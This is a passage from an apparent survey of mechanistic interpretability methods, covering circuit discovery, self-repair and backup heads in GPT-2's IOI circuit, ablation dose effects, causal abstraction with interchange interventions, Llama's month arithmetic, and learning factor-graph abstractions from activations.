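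How much a wrong choice reduced agreement with the network's answers depended heavily on the replacement values. When Geng and colleagues randomly edited the known IOI circuit and scored the results with ordinary patching, 6% of pairs were ranked in the wrong order, and the better-ranked circuit matched the network's answers 2.75 percentage points less often on average. When they scored edited Greater-Than circuits by zeroing, 53% of pairs were misranked, and the average drop in agreement was 25.5 points.

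### Learning to search

All of these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one network to prune circuits in GPT-2 Small. At each step, the network can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all the edges leaving one component, or stop. It is rewarded for making the circuit smaller and heavily penalised if faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka trained it on twelve variants of three tasks, then tested it on seven new behaviours.

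Without further training, it found circuits for the new behaviours with faithfulness between about 0.83 and 1. Extra training on each behaviour generally improved these circuits. The table shows how many edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of about 0.9. The last three rows include the extra training.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
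| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| A simple syllogism | 108 | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 |
| A country's capital | Not reached (best 0.72) | Not reached with 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest circuit for nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison, using about 3,400 to 20,000 forward passes for each. The learned search used about 2,500, excluding roughly 40,000 passes of extra training for each new behaviour and about 600,000 for the original training. It also searches only the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest, so part of the discovery is done before it starts. Khadka does not claim that it saves compute. The experiment does show that some skill at pruning carries over between behaviours. Networks trained from scratch on the new behaviours, for more than twice as long, ended with circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger.

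### How this differs from causal discovery

Like the PC algorithm, ACDC starts with every possible edge and then deletes some. But ACDC doesn't need an independence test, because it changes the activation and observes the output, so deterministic components aren't a problem for it. It also doesn't need to orient the edges, since the order of the layers fixes their direction.

PC is designed to recover every direct connection among its variables, whereas a circuit contains only the connections that matter for one task, as measured by one metric on one set of prompts. If the corrupted prompt in the IOI task replaces a name with a random one, for instance, the search targets the connections that help the model distinguish the right name from a random one.

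*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures how narrow such circuits are. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, circuits containing 5% of the network had these faithfulness scores:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| IOI | 0.15 | 1.06 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.84 |

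The circuit from mixed prompts does well on both tasks, and a researcher could not tell from its scores that it combines two separate mechanisms. High faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that a set of prompts involves a single mechanism.

### Why a chain of causes can have no effect

ACDC and most related methods keep an edge only if patching it changes the final output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this test can miss causes, because a cause of a cause often need not affect the final result. Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. Dependence is therefore not transitive, since it can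 hold at each step of a chain without holding between the chain's two ends.

Suppose we run ACDC on this story, with the boulder as the clean case and no boulder as the corrupted one. The hiker survives if there is no boulder or if he ducks.

1. Patching the edge from ducking to survival leaves the hiker standing in the boulder's path. He dies, so the edge stays.
2. Patching the edge from boulder to survival removes the danger. He lives, so ACDC deletes this edge.
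3. Patching the edge from boulder to ducking means that he doesn't duck. But after the previous deletion, the survival node receives "no boulder", so he lives and ACDC deletes this edge too.

The final graph includes the hiker's ducking but no cause for it. If ACDC had tested the direct edge from boulder to survival first, it would have deleted all three edges.

If B depends on A and C depends on B, then C is certain to depend on A when A can bring about every possible value of B and every path from A to C passes through B. Mueller thinks neurons, heads and features are unlikely to meet these conditions because information can bypass them. Information can't bypass the whole residual stream, but that is too large to interpret. He concludes that dependence will generally not be transitive in a network. This doesn't follow, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so dependence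 may be transitive even when they aren't met. Researchers can't assume transitivity, but they need experiments to find out how often it fails.

A real circuit had a gap like the one in the hiker's graph. Given a numbered list with items 1, 2 and 3, Pythia-70M predicts 4. Marks and colleagues' circuit for this behaviour includes a feature in the attention output of layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. Nothing in the circuit leads into this feature, so the circuit doesn't explain how the model recognises a sequence.

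To find out, Mueller ran the same search using the activation of the layer-3 feature as the target, instead of the difference between two possible next tokens. This revealed the missing steps. Features in layer 0 detect particular numbers, features in layer 1 detect series of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 detect increasing series. The layer-2 features then activate the succession feature. In a parallel chain, the first features detect all commas and later ones detect only commas in lists of numbers. The new circuit also suggests that the succession feature responds mainly to numbers, and less to other ordered lists. Mueller labelled the features by hand, so their descriptions are less certain than their effects.

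Including such local causes also added features for citations written as a number in brackets to the circuit, probably because the prompts contained many of them. If the search included local causes for every node, the graph would quickly become too large to read, and many of its nodes would have no measurable effect on the output.

Mueller considers it enough to keep the nodes that change the output when editing or pruning a model. Predicting how the model will behave on new kinds of input requires at least some of the local causes. He recommends searching with more varied prompts and testing the circuit on prompts that differ from the search prompts in controlled ways, which should help separate causes that matter generally from quirks of one dataset.

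## Backup components and joint causes that single interventions miss

Suppose a network's output is y = max(A, B), and on some prompt A and B are both 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Someone who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. The graph to be discovered is still the circuit for one behaviour, but it must also include components that affect the output only jointly, or only after another component is ablated.

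ACDC, the edge-deleting algorithm, finds half of this circuit. It first patches the edge from A. This doesn't change the output, so it leaves that edge patched. Patching the edge from B then does change the output, so it keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A. Either circuit reproduces the output without showing that there are two causes.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In an example of Ned Hall's that Mueller retells, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event depends on a cause if it happens with the cause and would not have happened without it. By this test, the shattering depends on neither rock, because the other would have broken the bottle anyway. An ablation applies the same test to a network, so Mueller expects ablation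 studies to miss redundant causes. The problem resembles a failure of the faithfulness assumption, where a real connection does not show up in the data.

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. This is preemption, and its counterpart in a network is a backup component that does little until someone ablates the primary one. If the backup compensates fully, ablating the primary component alone doesn't change the output. Mueller's claim that ordinary ablations would find the primary component and miss the backup is therefore true only when the backup compensates partially.

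Redundancy can also be partial. In another of Mueller's examples, two neurons both excite a third, whose response levels off, so removing either one lowers that response only slightly. A circuit search that drops components whose effects fall below a threshold could then discard both. If a network stores some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will miss more of those kinds. But Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of causes in a network often add up, and then single ablations detect each cause.

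### The cost of testing groups

Ablating components in groups is the obvious remedy, but the number of groups grows very fast, as the figures for GPT-2 Small's attention heads show.

| Groups to ablate | Number |
|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 |
| Pairs | 10,296 |
| Triples | 487,344 |
| Groups of any size | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

Testing pairs of edges takes even more interventions, since the network's 11,611 edges form about 67 million pairs. Testing pairs may also miss some joint causes. If y = max(A, B, C) and all three inputs are 1, ablating any two of them still leaves y at 1.

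Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, building up a group by repeatedly adding the component with the largest extra effect. In the three-way example, though, every option has zero effect in the first two steps, so those choices would be arbitrary.

### Self-repair before 2026

The best-known backups are in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When researchers ablated all three, the model still did the task because eight "backup name movers" compensated for most of the missing contribution. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the margin between the logits of the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as expected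 from their separate effects.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its severed heads.

Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair more systematically in 2024. They traced part of it to the rescaling step before the output. For example, if two contributions at right angles have lengths 3 and 4, their sum has length 5, and rescaling the sum to length 1 shrinks the first contribution to 0.6. If the second contribution is removed, rescaling shrinks the first only to 1, although the component that wrote it hasn't changed. They traced another part to a few late neurons that counteract an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and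 Sankarapu (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

### Removing the circuit and testing again

Conditional Co-Ablation starts from a set S of components that the researcher already knows, such as the three name movers. It scores every other component u by how much u's effect grows once S is gone:

score(u) = (size of u's ablation effect with S removed) − (size of u's ablation effect in the intact network).

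The size of an effect is the variance of the change in logits across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its normal probability, so changes to very unlikely tokens hardly count. In the max example with S = {A}, ablating B has no effect while A is present but a large effect once A is removed, so B scores high. A component whose ablation has an equally large effect in both conditions scores zero.

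Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible in the intact network. Let q be 1 when the primary components are present and 0 when they aren't, let b be the backup's activation, and let the output be

q + (1 − q)b.

While q is 1, ablating b changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero, just as for a component with no connection to the output. So no score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect can distinguish b from a disconnected component. The proof doesn't cover scores computed from several components together. In this example, the second derivative with respect to q and b is −1, which would reveal the backup without ablating anything.

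They also prove that the change in u's effect contains every interaction between u and the members of S, including those among three or more components. If y = max(A, B, C), removing A and B together reveals C's effect, which no test of pairs would do. Removing A alone reveals nothing, so the method depends on the researcher supplying enough of the circuit.

On the IOI task, researchers ranked the 141 heads that aren't name movers and used AUROC to measure how well each ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads.

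| Ranking | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.67 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting the intact effect | 0.76 |
| Interactions with one name mover at a time | 0.93 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Conditional Co-Ablation | 0.94 |

The subtraction clearly helps. The choice of heads to remove also matters, since removing other sets of three that did similar damage gave an average AUROC of only 0.40. Counting interactions beyond pairs added little accuracy here, but Conditional Co-Ablation takes 283 evaluations, compared with 567 for the pairwise version. Because so few heads are backups, AUROC can be high even when the shortlist includes many other heads, and only four of the top eight here were known backups.

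The labels also favour methods of this kind, because researchers originally identified the backups by what changed after they removed the name movers. A direct version of that measure scored 0.97. The simple correlation's score is more surprising, because it nearly matches the best result without any ablation.

Gong and colleagues therefore also tested whether the selected heads cause the repair. They removed the name movers and froze eight other heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond. Freezing the method's top eight heads reduced the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the known backups and 0.27 for random heads. Freezing the top eight by correlation reduced it by 1.97.

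To argue that their selection is nevertheless closer to the true backups, they removed the name movers plus each selection and compared the result with removing the name movers plus the known backups. The margins differed by 0.99 for their method, 1.24 for random heads and 1.79 for correlation, so this measure barely separates the method from chance. The advantage is clearer in the output distributions, where the KL divergence was 0.17 for their method and 0.47 for both correlation and random heads.

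The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The score correlated positively with a head's measured share of the repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four types of head, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding heads chosen by the score to a circuit for continuing repeated sequences improved the circuit more than adding random heads did. In five of the eight, it also improved the circuit more than adding the model's next most obvious candidates.

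### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues explain self-repair without a backup component that activates after ablation. Suppose A = 1, B = −0.6A and y = A + B, so the output is 0.4. Ablating A removes its direct contribution of 1, but the output falls by only 0.4 because B's contribution of −0.6 also disappears. Someone who expected a drop of 1 might mistakenly say that B repaired most of the damage.

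Unlike in the max example, a single ablation is enough to detect this, because ablating B in the intact network raises the output from 0.4 to 1.

To test the idea, Ahmad and colleagues varied the size of the intervention. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right answer.

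If a is a core neuron's activation on the statement and a′ its activation on the partner, any replacement value v corresponds to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, leaving the activation at 6 is a dose of +1, setting it to the midpoint of 4 is a dose of 0, and swapping in the partner's 2 is a dose of −1. Zero ablation is a dose of −2, which goes further than the swap. On the false statement, where 2 is the normal value, zero ablation is a dose of +2, so it strengthens the neuron's usual signal instead of reversing it. The dose from mean ablation also varies between pairs. A mean of 4 gives a dose of 0 for this pair but −3 for a true statement at 5 whose partner is at 4.5.

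At each dose, they measured the contribution E of units further downstream, mostly single neurons. E is the drop in the margin for the right answer when a unit takes the value it would have on the partner statement, with the core at the corresponding dose there. A positive E means that the unit supports the right answer. Between doses of +1 and −1, it roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

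The intercept, own, is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about whether the statement is true. The slope γ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the answer through the unit. A unit with a positive slope passes the signal on, while one with a negative slope works against it and is what Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight.

Of 81 downstream units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The units with negative slopes, or counterweights, all transmit some opposition to the core even when nothing has been ablated. A few still support the right answer overall because their own contribution outweighs this opposition. The 52-to-16 split may not hold for other units, since Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake".

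They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The fitted lines explained 65–91% of the variation at those test doses, depending on the model. The size of a unit's slope also correlated (0.55–0.82) with how closely its input weights align with the core neuron's output weights, so a researcher can use the weights alone to partly predict which units will respond. The weights did not predict whether the response would be support or opposition.

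### Where the line stops

The line does not fit most units outside the range of normal activations. One counterweight in Mistral's last layer has an intercept of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398. The measured values below are averages over true and false statements.

| Dose | E predicted by the line | E measured |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.79 | −0.76 |
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| −3 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| −5 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
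| −7 | 2.39 | 1.59 |

The neuron's contribution first rises faster than the line and then levels off. Only ten of the 68 units stayed on their lines beyond a dose of −1.

Even within the normal range, the straight line is an approximation. Linear interpolation between neighbouring measurements predicted the held-out doses with about a quarter of the line's squared error. The curvature is slight, and allowing for it hardly changes the slopes, but the tests don't show that the relationship is a straight line rather than some other smooth curve.

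### A standing property or a reaction

In one sense, all self-repair is a standing property, because the weights don't change during an ablation and each unit computes the same function of its inputs as before. The important difference between cases is whether that function is proportional or has a threshold, as in the max example, where B affects the output only when A falls below B.

Ahmad and colleagues take the straight lines as evidence against a threshold. This is persuasive for the average response of the 68 units, but each line averages over roughly 500 pairs of statements. If a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement, and those doses were evenly spread, the average would also be a straight line. Plotting the response on individual statements would settle this. Ahmad and colleagues also say their results do not rule out a unit that has almost no coupling in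 the intact model and activates only under ablation.

The IOI heads allow a direct comparison with Conditional Co-Ablation. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of two name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of those seven were known backups. A head already known for suppressing whatever token the model is about to predict had the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next steepest. Two other backups had slopes too close to zero to classify.

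The remaining head had a curved response, which became straight when the suppressing head was held fixed along with the name movers. This suggests that the curve came from an indirect path through the suppressing head.

Gong and colleagues' measurements fit this picture fairly well. The backups contributed 0.57 directly in the intact model, so as a group they were never fully dormant, and their response grew gradually as more name movers were removed. Rescaling doesn't explain most of this growth, since about 80% of it remained when the scale was held fixed. In the best-studied case, then, repair looks mostly like a standing property. The proof allows for perfectly dormant backups, but these experiments haven't found any.

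### Telling AND, OR and sums apart

Another way to find redundant causes is to run the patching experiment in both directions, noising (corrupted activations in a clean run) and denoising (the reverse). Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the difference to sort edges into three kinds of "gate". For a component with two inputs, changing one of them has these effects:

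| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND (needs both inputs) | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR (needs either input) | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER (sums its inputs) | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

An edge that appears only in the noising circuit therefore belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only in the denoising circuit belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears in both belongs to an ADDER. Classifying edges this way takes two circuit searches instead of a search over all groups.

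Chen and colleagues checked the AND, OR and ADDER labels on GPT-2 Small's IOI task by removing one or two edges into the same component, and the results matched all three definitions. For AND gates, removing the second edge added little damage. For OR gates, removing one edge did almost no damage. For ADDERs, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one.

The gates also explain why circuit searches tend to leave out backup components. A circuit can reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly with only one edge from each OR gate, so searching for the smallest faithful circuit favours deleting the others.

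The sorting works only if the two searches are equally strict. If the noising search keeps too many edges and the denoising search too few, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising result and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues deal with this by giving both circuits the same number of edges, but that guarantees mistakes when the true circuit has different numbers of AND and OR edges. For example, if it has 60 AND edges, 20 OR edges and 100 ADDER edges, noising should return 160 edges and denoising 120.

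Denoising can also miss preemption. If a backup's activation stays at zero while the primary component works, its clean value is zero, and restoring that value in a corrupted run has no effect. Conditional Co-Ablation would find this backup, because it lets the backup respond before testing it. Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive components as well as ablating active ones.

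### Directed simplicial complexes

A graph with ordinary arrows can't show that A and B affect C as a group. That would require an arrow that starts from a set of nodes. If both ends of an arrow can be sets, each of N components can be in the source, the target or neither, so there are on the order of 3ᴺ arrows to test. That is 6,561 for eight neurons and about 5 × 10⁶⁸ for 144 attention heads.

Bleher proposes a more compact structure, the directed simplicial complex, built from ordered lists of neurons called simplices. The list (A, C) is an ordinary arrow from A to C, and (A, B, C) means that suppressing A and B together shifts C. A list can enter the complex only if every shorter list made by dropping members is already in it, so (A, B, C) requires (A, B), (A, C) and (B, C). This rule lets the algorithm build longer lists from shorter ones. With N neurons and at most k in the source group,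 the number of candidate lists grows as Nᵏ⁺¹. For pairs of sources among 144 heads, that is about 3 million.

However, the rule excludes the example at the start of this section. If A and B vary independently and y = max(A, B), suppressing A alone doesn't shift y when both are 1. The list (A, y) is missing, so (A, B, y) can't enter. The structure can show that a group acts together only when its members also have detectable links individually.

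The arrows drawn by Bleher's method also mean something different from those in a circuit. The method changes the input until A's activation falls, then checks which other neurons have changed. It doesn't overwrite A, because that could create a combination of activations that no input produces. In the toy network where A and B both copy the input bit and only B affects the output, suppressing A this way means changing the bit, which also changes B and the output. The method would then draw an arrow from A to the output, although A has no effect on it. Bleher interprets such links as evidence that neurons help to represent the same feature, which is a safer reading than direct influence.

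So far, Bleher has tested the method only on tiny networks that sort points in a plane into four quadrants. In hand-built networks, it recovered the expected groups. Trained networks produced much larger complexes, with up to 365 simplices compared with at most 23 in the hand-built ones. But untrained networks with random weights produced complexes of similar size. For one of the two designs, five of the twelve untrained complexes were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant, so a large complex is not evidence that training has organised neurons into groups.

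## High-level causal models, proposed by people or learned from activations

A circuit lists the heads, neurons or features behind a behaviour without showing what algorithm they carry out. A high-level causal model summarises the computation as a small graph of meaningful variables. Researchers usually propose this graph themselves and test it by intervening in the network, but a method from June 2026 tries to learn it from activations.

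### What makes a small model true of a network

Return to the high-level model for adding three digits, a, b and c:

S = a + b

Y = S + c

Every network that gets the sums right gives the same answers as this model on ordinary prompts, even if it never computes a + b, so only interventions can test for the variable S.

Geiger and colleagues define causal abstraction using two translations. One, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the small model. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the small model. The small model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i in a chosen set,

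τ(network under i) = small model under ω(i).

On the left, someone intervenes in the network, runs it and summarises the result. On the right, they summarise the intervention and then run the small model with it. Both must give the same result.

Suppose a network has two neurons, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c, and outputs h₁ + h₂. If we set h₁ to 9 on a prompt with c = 3, the network outputs 12, which translates to S = 9 and Y = 12 in the small model. If we instead translate the intervention first, it becomes do(S = 9), and running the small model with it also gives Y = 12.

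The translation can discard detail. Geiger and colleagues show that if each high-level variable gets its own group of neurons, the translation always breaks down into three steps: dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that don't need to be distinguished. One of their examples uses three neurons to output the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. The first neuron holds x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, the second does the same for x₂ − x₁, and the third holds x₁ + x₂. The output is half the sum of the three. Dropping the third neuron, merging the other two, and keeping only the information about which number is larger leaves a model with one yes-or-no variable, whether x₁ is larger. The model outputs x₁ if it is and x₂ if it isn't.

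### Interchange interventions on three adding networks

An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test a high-level causal model. The experimenter runs the network on a base prompt but replaces the value of one component with its value from a source prompt, then makes the same swap in the matching variable of the causal model to predict the network's output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials in which the two outputs agree.

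Let the base prompt be 1, 2, 3 and the source prompt 4, 5, 7. The small model takes S = 9 from the source and c = 3 from the base, so it predicts 12. Here are three networks that all add perfectly:

- Network 1 has h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c, and outputs h₁ + h₂.
- Network 2 has h₁ = a and h₂ = b + c, and outputs h₁ + h₂.
- Network 3 has h₁ = a + b + c and h₂ = a + b − c, and outputs h₁.

| Network | Part matched with S | Output (prediction: 12) | IIA on random digits |
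|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₁ | 12 | 100% |
| 2 | h₁ | 9 | 10% |
| 2 | h₂ | 13 | 6.7% |
| 2 | both neurons | 16 | 10% |
| 3 | h₁ | 16 | 10% |
| 3 | h₂ | 6 | 6.7% |
| 3 | the average of h₁ and h₂ | 12 | 100% |

Network 2 never computes a + b, so no choice works. Network 3 computes a + b but spreads it over both neurons. The average of its neurons is 3 on the base prompt and 9 on the source prompt. The patch therefore raises both neurons by 6, and the output rises from 6 to 12.

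Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. It adjusts a set of directions by gradient descent until patching along them produces the outputs that the small model predicts. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task in which a network sees two pairs of shapes and must answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. They built one network by hand to compute "first pair equal" and "second pair equal" separately. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and the small model correctly predicted the result of every patch, including all 531,441 combinations of one base and two source prompts. In a network trained on the same task, this algorithm was not apparent from the weights, but DAS found a rotation of the activations that revealed it.

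Researchers need to compare an IIA score with chance. In the adding networks, wrong matches succeed up to 10% of the time, and on a task with yes-or-no answers they could easily succeed half the time. Because DAS trains its directions to produce the predicted outputs, researchers also have to test them on new pairs of prompts. Even then, several small models may fit equally well.

### How Llama works out what month it will be

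In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used these tools to find out how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Language models represent the months as points on a circle, so Llama might start at August and move six steps round. Or it might treat August as 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14, and convert 14 to February. Both algorithms give the same answers, but only the second has a variable with the value 14.

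Llama answered every question correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% when the count went past December. If Llama were counting around a circle, passing December should be no harder than passing any other month, so these mistakes are a first clue that it may be doing something else.

Feucht and colleagues then ran DAS separately on four tasks: months, weekdays, 24-hour times and plain sums of numbers up to 100. They trained it on 3,584 pairs of prompts that Llama answers correctly and tested it on 512 others. At each layer, they looked for up to 8 directions (16 for hours and sums) in the last token's 4,096-dimensional residual stream, separately for the starting point, the offset and the answer. For example, patching the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make Llama answer December.

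These are the best IIA scores at layer 18:

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The score for the starting month falls by about 80 points after the MLP, which suggests that this MLP combines the starting month with the offset. In ordinary addition problems, the two numbers are harder to separate even before the MLP.

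An algorithm that moves round a circle also has a starting point, an offset and an answer, so high scores here don't rule it out. The decisive experiment patches activations from one task into another. If Llama converts months to numbers, patching the layer-18 result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should produce February. It did so about as often as Llama answers comparable month questions correctly without patching. Across months, weekdays and hours, such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

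Patching in the other direction reveals the intermediate sum. When Feucht and colleagues patched from a month question into an addition prompt, Llama output the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting the times it output 114 instead of 14. The patch never made the name of a month more likely. Month questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers even though the answer to both is September, a difference that a circle of twelve months could not represent.

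On month questions that Llama got wrong, the same patch still revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. For "twenty months after October", for instance, it gave 30. In these cases Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

Patched weekday sums came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In a later experiment, the numbering that worked best had Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues call this part messy and can't explain either numbering. They chose both after seeing the results, so the weekday patches are weaker evidence than the month patches.

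### The neurons that do the adding

Feucht and colleagues searched the layer-18 MLP for neurons whose output lies largely in the directions DAS had found for the answer to plain sums. They found 28, about 0.2% of the MLP's neurons. Zeroing these cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The same test for months, weekdays and hours found only one neuron outside these 28.

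These neurons represent a number by its position in several cycles, with lengths of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The number 14, for example, is at position 0 in the cycle of 2 and position 4 in the cycles of 5 and 10. These lengths suit decimal numbers, whereas months would need a cycle of 12 and weekdays a cycle of 7. One neuron with a cycle of 10 responds similarly to 06:00 and 16:00. Two others track whether the sum is odd or even. Zeroing only these two made Llama favour neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

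Feucht and colleagues also changed the cycles directly, using directions learned from plain sums alone. This moved the average answer towards the chosen number on all four tasks. But they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, and the intervention largely failed on some prompts. Later layers therefore probably also use information about the sum other than the cycles at layer 18.

The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards. The high-level model's arrow from the sum to the month is well tested, but the study doesn't explain how Llama's later layers turn a sum such as 14 into February.

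### Hidden factors between neurons

Feucht and colleagues could propose an algorithm because people know how to count months. Nobody could propose one for a network that predicts how proteins fold if the network uses principles that biologists haven't discovered. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the high-level model from the network's activations. Most earlier methods for learning abstractions also need data from the high-level model, so someone must already have that model.

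The method assumes that neurons influence one another only through a few hidden factors. In a factor graph, arrows run only from neurons to factors and from factors to neurons. The factors are the variables of the high-level model.

Three tables of zeros and ones describe such a graph. Q records which neurons feed which factors, R records which neurons each factor feeds, and A records which neurons affect which other neurons. They are related by

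A = Q ⋄ Rᵀ,

where ⋄ is a matrix product that only asks whether a route exists. Entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if at least one factor k has both Qᵢₖ = 1 and Rⱼₖ = 1.

Suppose neurons X₁, X₂ and X₃ are in one layer and X₄, X₅ and X₆ in the next, with two factors between them. Each row shows where the arrows from one node lead:

| From | Z₁ | Z₂ | X₄ | X₅ | X₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
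| X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z₁ | | | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Z₂ | | | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Q contains the entries from neurons to factors, Rᵀ those from factors to neurons, and A those from neurons to neurons. X₂ reaches X₅ through both factors, so an ordinary matrix product would put a 2 in their entry in A, but ⋄ gives 1.

The savings come with size. Two layers of 32 neurons have 1,024 possible arrows between them, while three factors need at most 192 links.

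### Anchors

An algorithm that has learned A must still split it into Q and R, and the split isn't always unique. Suppose each of three neurons in one layer affects all but one of the three neurons in the next, and each leaves out a different one. One split gives each first-layer neuron its own factor, which feeds two second-layer neurons, while another gives each second-layer neuron its own factor, which receives input from two first-layer neurons. Both splits use three factors and produce the same A.

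Saulus and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring every factor to have at least one in-anchor, a neuron that feeds only that factor, and at least one out-anchor, a neuron that only that factor feeds. In the table above, X₁ and X₄ are the anchors of Z₁, and X₃ and X₆ are the anchors of Z₂. Nobody has to know in advance which neurons are anchors.

With anchors, we can read the factors directly from A. The rows for X₁ (1 1 0) and X₃ (0 1 1) don't contain each other, but the row for X₂ (1 1 1) contains both. The two smallest rows belong to the in-anchors and are the rows of Rᵀ. Similarly, the smallest columns, those of X₄ and X₆, are the columns of Q. X₁ affects X₄ but not X₆, so X₁ and X₄ belong to the same factor.

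This condition is weaker than the one in many theories of abstraction, where each neuron may belong to only one high-level variable. Here, X₂ and X₅ can belong to both factors. The condition is still restrictive, because some factors may have no anchors if every neuron contributes to several concepts, as often seems to happen in language models.

### What the theorems guarantee

If a factor graph produced the activations, the model over its factors is a causal abstraction of the model over its neurons. Saulus and colleagues prove this for interventions that fix neurons at chosen values. If a later factor Z₃ depends on X₄ and X₆, fixing X₄ replaces X₄'s part of the formula for Z₃ in the high-level model and leaves X₆'s part unchanged. This is more complicated than do(S = 9) because it changes the formula for Z₃ without fixing Z₃'s value.

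A second result says that with anchors, A determines Q and R completely, except for the order in which one numbers the factors.

The values of the factors are less certain. If a factor represents a + b, one could replace it with (a + b)³ and have the neurons that take it as input compute the cube root first, without changing the network's activations. Saulus and colleagues prove that if the functions either into or out of the factors are linear, only the scale and zero point of the values are undetermined. A factor for a + b could then be recovered as 2(a + b) + 1, but not as (a + b)³.

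Another theorem limits how much a learned high-level model can differ from the network. The limit shrinks as the model predicts the activations better, provided the model's functions have bounded slopes. But the limit depends on the product of those slopes along the graph, so steep functions could make it too loose to be useful.

### The training objective and the layer constraint

The algorithm, called UCAD, adapts an earlier method for learning factor graphs. For each neuron and factor, it learns the probabilities that the neuron feeds the factor, that the factor feeds the neuron, or that they have no link. At each training step it samples a graph, computes the factors from the neurons that feed them, and uses the factors to predict the neurons downstream:

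zₖ = Fₖ(neurons that feed factor k)

xⱼ = Gⱼ(factors that feed neuron j) + noise

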